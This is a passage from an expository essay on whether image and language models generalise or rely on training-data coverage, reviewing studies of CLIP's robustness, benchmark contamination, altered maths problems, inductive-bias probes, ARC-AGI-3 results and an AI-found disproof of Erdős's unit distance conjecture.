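Unlike earlier image models, CLIP learned from sentences instead of category labels, was trained by comparing images with captions, and used images from all over the web. Any of these differences could have made it robust. Captions were a plausible explanation, because a sentence can describe what a drawing and a photograph of a guitar have in common.

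Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated these possibilities. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. One photograph labelled "payphone" in ImageNet, for example, had the title "A Phone Call at Night". They then trained one model on the images with their captions, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with their ImageNet labels.

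The model trained on captions was no more robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, and neither model came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, made the model more accurate but no more robust. The caption model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches, so a difference in robustness could hardly have shown up on the sketches. ImageNetV2 was a better test because the model scored 24.0% on it.

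Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that was already known to produce robust CLIP models. They first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category.

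| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then category names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model was nearly as accurate as CLIP and about as robust. It still relied on captions for its labels, but it used only single names from them.

The training method doesn't seem to be responsible either. CLIP is trained by pulling matching pairs together and pushing others apart, and models trained on ImageNet with similar image-only methods had little or no effective robustness. In over a hundred trials, the wording of the labels made no difference beyond its effect on accuracy. The number of images alone can't explain the result, because earlier work found that training on a random sample of a dataset lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted data together, along the same line.

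The remaining explanation is the choice of training images, and later evidence supports it. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models trained on any of six large web datasets were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not. Captions helped indirectly by letting OpenAI use hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

### Near copies and whole kinds of picture

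Varied data could make a model robust in several ways. The web data might contain near copies of the test images, or at least many pictures of the same kind. It might also be varied enough to teach the model features that work on kinds of picture it has never seen. Only this last case would be generalisation beyond the pretraining data.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the first possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* OpenAI never released CLIP's training images, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of images from the web. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training photographs. The sketches were meant to be unlike the training data, which was true for models trained on ImageNet but not for a model trained on the web.

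The researchers measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest match in LAION, using the image features of another CLIP model. On sketches whose nearest match had a similarity of only 0.38, CLIP was right 35% of the time. On sketches with a duplicate in the training data, it was right up to 69% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because oddly drawn objects are both hard to recognise and unlikely to have a close match. But 35% is far better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

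To find out whether the close matches were responsible, the researchers removed them from the training data and trained CLIP again. They started with a version of LAION that had about 200 million images after redundant ones were removed. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. Suppose a sketch of a guitar has a similarity of 0.6 with the closest ImageNet photograph. A LAION sketch of a guitar with a similarity of 0.8 would be deleted, while a watercolour of a guitar or a sketch of a violin might have a similarity of only 0.5 and stay.

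After this, LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. Accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not explain CLIP's success.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by some of the same researchers, corrected the interpretation. The first experiment had deleted individual images but left many other drawings and paintings in the training data. This time, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish natural images from renditions, such as drawings, and used it to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did significantly worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that CLIP's original success came from having renditions in its training data.

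The classifier that divided the images must have made some mistakes. But any drawings it left among the photographs would have helped the model do better on drawings, so such mistakes can't explain the poor result. The smaller dataset is also unlikely to explain a weakness specific to renditions, because randomly shrinking a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged.

The experiments support different conclusions because they removed different images from the training data. The first removed the drawings closest to each test image and showed that CLIP can use what it learns from some drawings to recognise others, which is a real form of generalisation and rules out simple copying. The second removed nearly all the drawings and showed that a model trained on photographs alone is much worse at recognising drawings. The paper calls the presence of other pictures of the same kind "domain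 contamination", which stretches the usual meaning of contamination. The term normally means that the test items themselves were in the training data, whereas training on similar pictures only makes a good result less surprising.

Another result from the 2023 study fits this reading. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 50 to 150 million images from their reduced collection. Accuracy fell much faster when they started with the images most similar to the test set than when they removed images at random, and it fell little when they started with the least similar. They also put together a set of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M, that trained CLIP about as well as 200 million did. Because they chose these images for their resemblance to six ImageNet-based tests, the smaller set may be worse for other purposes.

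CLIP's advantage also depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had more effective robustness than ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, but not on two synthetic ones, in which researchers alter existing images by computer. This may be because the web has many more drawings than artificially altered photographs. That explanation is uncertain, because some alterations, such as blur, are also common in ordinary photographs.

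### How often a concept appears

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measures how often a concept occurs in the training data, which is more informative than whether it occurs at all when the data contain hundreds of millions of images. The researchers searched web datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs and counted the pairs in which both the image and the caption matched each concept. They compared these counts with CLIP models' zero-shot accuracy on 17 classification datasets, with subjects from pets and food to aircraft and satellite images. They also tested image and caption retrieval, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

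Researchers found that each tenfold increase in how often a concept appears in the training data improves a model's performance on that concept by roughly the same amount. For example, suppose a model recognises 40% of the pictures of a bird species that appears 1,000 times in its training data, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. It would need 10,000 pictures of the species to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

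This is a serious problem for rare things, because there may not be 100,000 pictures of the bird anywhere. But the finding is a correlation, and rare concepts are often harder to recognise for other reasons. Dogs are more common on the web than a particular aircraft variant, but they are also easier to identify, and OpenAI had reported that CLIP was weak on fine distinctions between aircraft, car models and flowers. To test whether frequency itself matters, an experiment would have to change how often a concept appears and keep everything else the same.

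The curve shows that learning a concept takes many examples, and that a good average on a benchmark can hide very poor results on its rarer categories. This doesn't mean that CLIP only memorises, because a model that could only recall its training images would fail on every new photograph of a dog, however many dogs it had stored.

### Is wide coverage enough?

A defender of CLIP could reply that training on the web is meant to cover as many kinds of picture as possible, so that fewer are new when someone uses the model. If the film website is used to sort readers' drawings of actors, it doesn't matter that CLIP learned about drawings from other drawings. A model trained on ImageNet would have been less useful for this task.

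This is a good answer if the coverage really is wide enough. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, calls the hope that a large and varied dataset will make everything effectively in-distribution a "naive assumption". Its example is MNIST's handwritten digits. CLIP could read printed text in images, but it got only 88% of the digits right, compared with 99.75% for people. Even logistic regression on the raw pixels does better, though unlike CLIP it has labelled digits to learn from. CLIP's developers searched the pretraining data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits.

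The sketches and the digits illustrate the two meanings of "out-of-distribution". Sketches are outside ImageNet's training photographs but well within CLIP's pretraining data, and the evidence that broad pretraining helps with them is strong. Handwritten digits were outside CLIP's pretraining data too, as drawings were for the model trained only on natural images. Both models did much worse on these unfamiliar images, though 88% on the digits is far above the 10% expected from guessing. These models therefore generalise somewhat to unfamiliar kinds of picture, but much less than the original comparison with ResNet-101 suggested.

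The controlled experiments all used models in the style of CLIP, and newer systems were trained on more data, which outsiders often can't inspect. In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) judge that robust transfer is still uncommon in vision. They also find that many astronomy models have the architecture of a foundation model, but few have clearly been shown to transfer between instruments or tasks. They define transfer as remaining useful on a different distribution from the training data, so CLIP's results on sketches would hardly count as transfer.

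The newest robotics models have the same difficulty. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. Developers usually build them by taking a model pretrained on web images and text and training it further on recordings of robots. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) report that experiments have repeatedly confirmed the value of the web data, and that more varied robot data improves performance on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. However, there is little evidence that such models can control a new type of robot without further training.

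One early model could follow an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. If the robot recordings contained no such task, this was transfer from the web data to the robot. But the web is full of pictures of both, so we may learn little from this about how the robot would handle an object that was new to the whole system. Stulp and colleagues write that pretraining on huge, loosely curated datasets makes it hard to define transfer, let alone measure it. They want developers to document what the pretraining data cover and to specify which objects, tasks and robots are new in each test. However, they are unsure whether anyone can still make these distinctions for models trained on thousands of types of object and environment.

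## Language models tested on reworded and altered problems

To find out how CLIP recognised sketches, researchers deleted similar pictures from its training data and retrained it. Retraining a large language model is too expensive to do often, so researchers usually search the training text or alter the test questions.

A test might include this problem: "Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have?" A model might answer 190 because its training data contained this question or the same problem in other words, perhaps about loaves in a bakery. Or it might have learned how to turn such stories into sums, which is what the test's designers want to measure.

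Anyone with the training text can find exact copies of test problems by searching for shared strings. OpenAI searched for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Finding paraphrases requires comparing meanings. Searching the text cannot establish that a model has learned the method for solving a problem, so researchers test for this with new or altered problems.

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a test. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability a model assigns to a test item, first alone and then preceded by another item from the same dataset. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the probability, because it shows the style of the questions. If the model trained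 on the dataset, the extra item helps little and often lowers the probability. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable.

This method distinguished training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. But after fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model got a high contamination score on MMLU questions it had not seen. A high score therefore shows that a model is familiar with a kind of question, but can't prove that it saw particular ones. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

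### Equivalent questions in an open training corpus

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data directly for paraphrases of test questions, which they could do because the model's developers publish the data. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question, and they call training on such duplicates soft contamination.

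The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used one model to convert every passage and test question into a list of numbers, which a program compared to find the passages closest to each question. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to assess up to 100 candidate passages per question from each of five datasets, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash had flagged.

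Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the programming contest problems from CodeForces. The researchers found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, they found word-for-word copies of about half the test set, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the paraphrases.

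The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such a function. The CodeForces result is more surprising but less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms can inflate the figures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of pairs, 100 unrelated candidates will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. A manual check found that Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged up to 5.5%, so the result depends heavily on how many of these mistakes the second judge caught.

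The researchers then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of each benchmark, using either the original questions or equivalent ones, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
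| MuSR, exact questions | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, equivalent questions | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, before fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact questions | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, equivalent questions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, so the model can't simply have memorised answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the improvement extended to new questions from the same benchmark but not to the related benchmark. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy on the other half by 6.5 points, while equivalent puzzles didn't raise it and sometimes lowered it.

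The evidence that the generalisation was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it happened. The benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance, and a model can fail such a test even after a real improvement. ZebraLogic was compared with a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The only closely related pair was MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of Python exercises, and there the improvement did transfer, by almost 12 points.

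In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 equivalent MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes, accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates, in Olmo 3 and in two Qwen models. But they based the number of duplicates on MBPP, and MuSR had no natural duplicates, so that number is realistic for a benchmark of standard exercises but not for an unusual one. All three models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the search for duplicates covered only one developer's data.

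### Altering a problem

If nobody can search the training data, a tester can change the question so that remembering the original no longer helps. The kiwi problem can be altered in three ways:

| Version | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original: 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, twice Friday's number on Sunday | 190 |
| New name and numbers: Mia picks 31 plums, then 46, then twice 31 | 139 |
| Irrelevant clause: five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 |
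| New rule: the numbers are in base 9 | 212 |

In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Sunday's number is 88, as in base 10, because doubling 4 doesn't reach nine. The right-hand column adds up to twenty (4 + 8 + 8), which is two nines with 2 left over, so one writes 2 and carries 2. The next column adds up to nineteen (4 + 5 + 8 + 2), which is two nines with 1 left over, so the answer is 212. Someone who understands addition can work this out from the rule, but someone relying on memorised base-10 sums would get 190.

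Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. These were GPT-4's scores on two-digit addition when they told it to think step by step:

| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction, since 90% of the time it could name the next number in base 9. Changing other rules also lowered its accuracy. When the researchers told it that a version of Python numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, it correctly predicted the output of 24.8% of programs, down from 73.5%. When they swapped the knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give about 50%.

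An altered rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and that base 11 requires an extra symbol. But GPT-4 did better in base 8, where sums are longer still, and in base 16, which requires six extra symbols. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so familiarity is the more likely explanation. Worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 had some general ability to do addition, which the bare instruction didn't bring out. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in such models.

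### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on altered versions of questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also added steps to some problems and irrelevant clauses to others.

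| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Up to two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The kiwi problem comes from this study. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

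The small drops in the third column are the weakest part of the evidence. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so scores from 65% to 83% would be unremarkable. The instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B scored 74% on the original questions and roughly 69% to 81% on the 50 altered sets.

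They also found that at least one template made the arithmetic harder. The original question involved 62 toys, while the altered versions had between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, by 4.5 points on this question. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points across all the questions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight. They confirmed that the altered questions had larger numbers overall, and when they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, no longer had trouble when it could write a Python program to do the arithmetic. For two others, they found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

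A drop that isn't significant for one model may still be real, and most of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions. But they all answered the same 100 questions, and larger numbers in the altered versions would lower all their scores. The evidence for memorisation is therefore weak for most of the models. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that the drops would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, though they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their paper's main point.

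### Do newer models still fail?

GPT-4o's score fell by more than 30 points when problems included clauses meant to be irrelevant, a drop too large to be noise. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many of these clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. The original clauses are not public, so the test used 945 new ones generated by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses gave last month's price for an item as well as the current one. The drop was about as large as in 2024 when all the new clauses were used, but with only the 117 it was at most two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

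This is good evidence that the original test exaggerated the problem, but the filter may have made the new test too easy. If one language model recognises a clause as irrelevant, others can probably ignore it too. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the kiwi mistake, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

Other recent tests suggest that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant material. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared irrelevant clauses with neutral filler. When models wrote out their reasoning, filler containing numbers lowered accuracy by about five points, roughly half as much as irrelevant clauses did. Filler without numbers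 had no measurable effect, so stray numbers seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy.

Accuracy can still drop sharply when harder problems are altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways. Most closed models held up well, but accuracy fell by an average of 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47% for an open Qwen3 model. All the models coped fairly well when only words were substituted. Some open models' accuracy fell to zero when the text was distorted or encoded visually, but these alterations test reading as much as reasoning. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts reworded an olympiad problem without changing its answer, and the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20%. The organisers chose this as an example of a rewording that caused failures, so it doesn't show how common such failures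 are.

Models also still make mistakes in unfamiliar number bases. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu's addition prompt and prints several answers to 66 + 50 in base 7. Some are correct (146), but one is 116, which would be the answer in base 10.

### Which documents an answer draws on

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much individual pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. They used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training text.

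For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the most influential documents often stated the answer. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, the same documents tended to influence all questions of the same kind. These documents often demonstrated a procedure with a formula or code, and usually didn't contain the answer. For example, a page of code that calculates the slope of a line could help with any question about slopes.

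This is evidence against the idea that the models look up answers to mathematical problems. However, the sample was a small part of the training data, so the rest may have contained some answers. The problems were also simple and standard, and the study can't show what happens when no document demonstrates the procedure. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the importance of procedures with experiments in which models learned more from language, code and mathematics if they had first trained on abstract procedural data.

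These findings make soft contamination harder to separate from ordinary learning. Code that flattens a nested list is a semantic duplicate of an MBPP question, but it also demonstrates a procedure. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a textbook example could contaminate a test by teaching the method well enough for a model to solve a question. Whether that is a problem depends on what the score is meant to show. It can still show that the model can write such functions, but not that it could have invented the method.

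### Success on one test and success on another

Even when a test is fair, a model's score on one unfamiliar dataset may be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar". They trained on one dataset and tested on seven others. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

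A model tends to improve on every test as it learns the task better. To remove this effect, the researchers compared the model's score on each outside test, at many points during training, with the score predicted from its performance on data like its training data. This measure is much like effective robustness for image models. Beating the prediction on one test sometimes went with beating it on another, as would be expected if generalisation were a single ability. But for other pairs of tests the relation was negative, and the same pair could have a positive relation in one model and a negative one in another.

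The study covers only one task and models with up to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on up to 128 examples. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat success on reworded school mathematics as evidence about how models handle reworded contracts.

### Covering every common task

Developers may not need this kind of generalisation if they can include every common task in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own project and accept it as valid. The same argument supports training CLIP on as many kinds of picture as possible. A developer who finds a gap can add more examples.

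They reply that developers should then say openly that their tests are not separate from their training data. They add that filling gaps between known cases, however well a model does it, may not be the same as handling cases outside them. Wu and colleagues similarly accept that task-specific skill is useful for familiar tasks, but want a system that can also handle new ones.

Rare tasks are the main difficulty for this strategy. Suppose that 95% of requests belong to tasks the developer has covered, and the model succeeds on 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 92%, even though it fails on most requests for unusual tasks. Benchmark scores will probably not reflect this, because common tasks are easier to collect and developers know which benchmarks matter. Adding data also becomes less worthwhile as tasks get rarer, since each new set of examples helps fewer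 people. Developers can't add solutions to open problems in mathematics, because none are known.

Training data on common tasks can still help with rare tasks that use the same procedures. Users can also supply some of the missing data themselves. In one test, 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. A law firm with an obscure type of contract could put a few solved cases in the prompt and keep others out to check the results.

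## Whether models learn underlying rules: orbits, puzzles and unsolved mathematics

GPT-4's mistakes in base 9 suggested that it was adding partly by methods that only work in base 10. Similarly, any accurate model may have learned the rule that generates the data, or only a shortcut that gives the same answers on the cases the model has seen.

Suppose a planet circles its star every six months. Measured once a month, its horizontal position is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and then 1 again. A simple shortcut, subtracting the previous position from the latest one, predicts each next position exactly (0.5 − 1 = −0.5, then −0.5 − 0.5 = −1) without using mass or gravity. Newton's law gives the same positions, but it also implies that a planet twice as far from the star would take about 17 months to complete an orbit, while the shortcut would still predict six.

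### A probe for what a model assumes

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, judge whether a model has learned an underlying rule by how it extrapolates from very little data. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of answer it tends towards when filling the gaps between its examples. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics needs only a few measurements of a new physical quantity, because they expect it to depend on masses, positions and velocities. The paper's inductive-bias probe tests whether a pretrained model has a similar bias.

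The simplest version uses Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares. The researchers pretrained several networks to predict the next move in 20 million game transcripts. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that keeps track of the board should treat those transcripts alike. To test this, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled transcripts and had it label other transcripts. They did this with 100 sets of labels and computed two scores. One measures whether transcripts that lead to the same board get the same label, and the other whether different boards get different labels often enough. A perfect model scores 1 on both, while one that answers 0 every time does well only on the first.

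These are the results for a transformer, with a separate task in the last column.

| | Same board, same label | Different boards told apart | Judging who has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| With pretraining | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

The pretrained transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model did no better on the probe than the same network without pretraining. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it groups boards by which moves they allow, which is enough to predict legal moves. It was worse at telling two boards apart when they had the same legal moves (0.458) than when their legal moves differed (0.625).

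The last column complicates this, because pretraining helped a great deal with counting tiles, which also depends on the board. The transformer had therefore learned something about the board that the random labels did not reveal. Vafa and colleagues write that models with better probe scores transfer better to such tasks, but they print the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation with accuracy on a task about the edges of the board is −0.96, so better probe scores went with worse transfer, mainly because of one untrained network with an extreme score. I am therefore cautious about the Othello result.

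### Orbits without gravity

For the main experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planets stay where they are.

They then asked it about force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

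F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. For comparison, they used a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar cases. The search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

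The strange formulas make the failure look slightly worse than it was, because the search that produced them also fits the model's errors. The network may not be computing cosines of cosines, but its force predictions were clearly wrong.

A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass hardly affects its orbit. The orbit therefore doesn't reveal one of the quantities in the formula, which could have made the task impossible. To address this, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true forces from each test orbit. Because the masses don't change along an orbit, the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They also pretrained a second model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

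The objection about size and data is harder to answer. The model had about 1/1,600 as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained only on positions. Once it could predict those almost perfectly, learning a deeper rule would have improved its predictions very little. A model also trained to predict tides or the paths of rockets might have needed such a rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction on one narrow task doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the rule, but weak evidence about models with broad training.

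Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of such models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. In the prompt they published, each known value multiplied by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, so the missing values could be calculated from the positions. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but they still failed to apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

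### Puzzles with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests newer models on something similar, using puzzle games on a grid. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels add new mechanics. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

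By November the scores looked very different:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November ones. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one.

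This gap shows that a low score can reflect forgetting. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement since March probably didn't come from better reasoning. Constantin (2026) drew a stronger conclusion about Astra in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, where "harness" means the software that connects the model to the game. But the model still had to work out the rules of the game, which memory doesn't contain.

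Practice on similar games could explain more of it. Some of the games are public, and a developer could generate thousands more in the same style for reinforcement learning. A model might learn to try each action once, look for keys and doors, and expect each level to build on the last. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that the fixed puzzles of earlier ARC tests became vulnerable to overfitting as developers began to target them in their training data.

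Practice can't teach a model the rules of a game it has never seen, however. ARC Prize used unpublished games for these scores, though testing a company's model means sending the games to that company's servers. Blind trial and error is also an unlikely explanation. An early version of the benchmark allowed up to 96,000 actions in each hidden game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which leaves plenty of room for systematic search, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

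It also took notes on what it found, which in one game included the direction of a hub, the lengths of the parts attached to it and what each control did. Gary Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, welcomed them in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but asked how robust the ability is. The benchmark can't be used to settle this, because all its games share a format. Each game is new but may belong to a familiar family, as with the regression tasks that Raventós and colleagues used. Games with a different format, from designers with no connection to ARC, would be a better test.

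### A new arrangement of points

A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain the proof and trace where its ideas came from in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

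On a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/5 it has twelve, because a point three steps across and four steps up is one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36. Erdős used grids like these, but the number of neighbours grows extremely slowly as points are added. He conjectured that no arrangement of n points does much better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs at distance 1 eventually stays below n^(1+ε).

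OpenAI's model found arrangements that beat this limit for one fixed ε. The points of a grid, treated as complex numbers, all come from a single number system, the whole numbers with the square root of −1 added. The model instead used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. Each number in these systems has f complex coordinates, and f grows along the sequence. The model chose systems in which a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Keeping one coordinate of each number then gives points in the plane, with many pairs one unit apart.

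The benefit comes from exponential growth. Suppose there are n = 100^f points and each has 2^f neighbours at distance 1. The number of pairs at distance 1 is then about half of 200^f, or roughly n^1.15, and the exponent stays the same however large f becomes. The real exponent is much smaller, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

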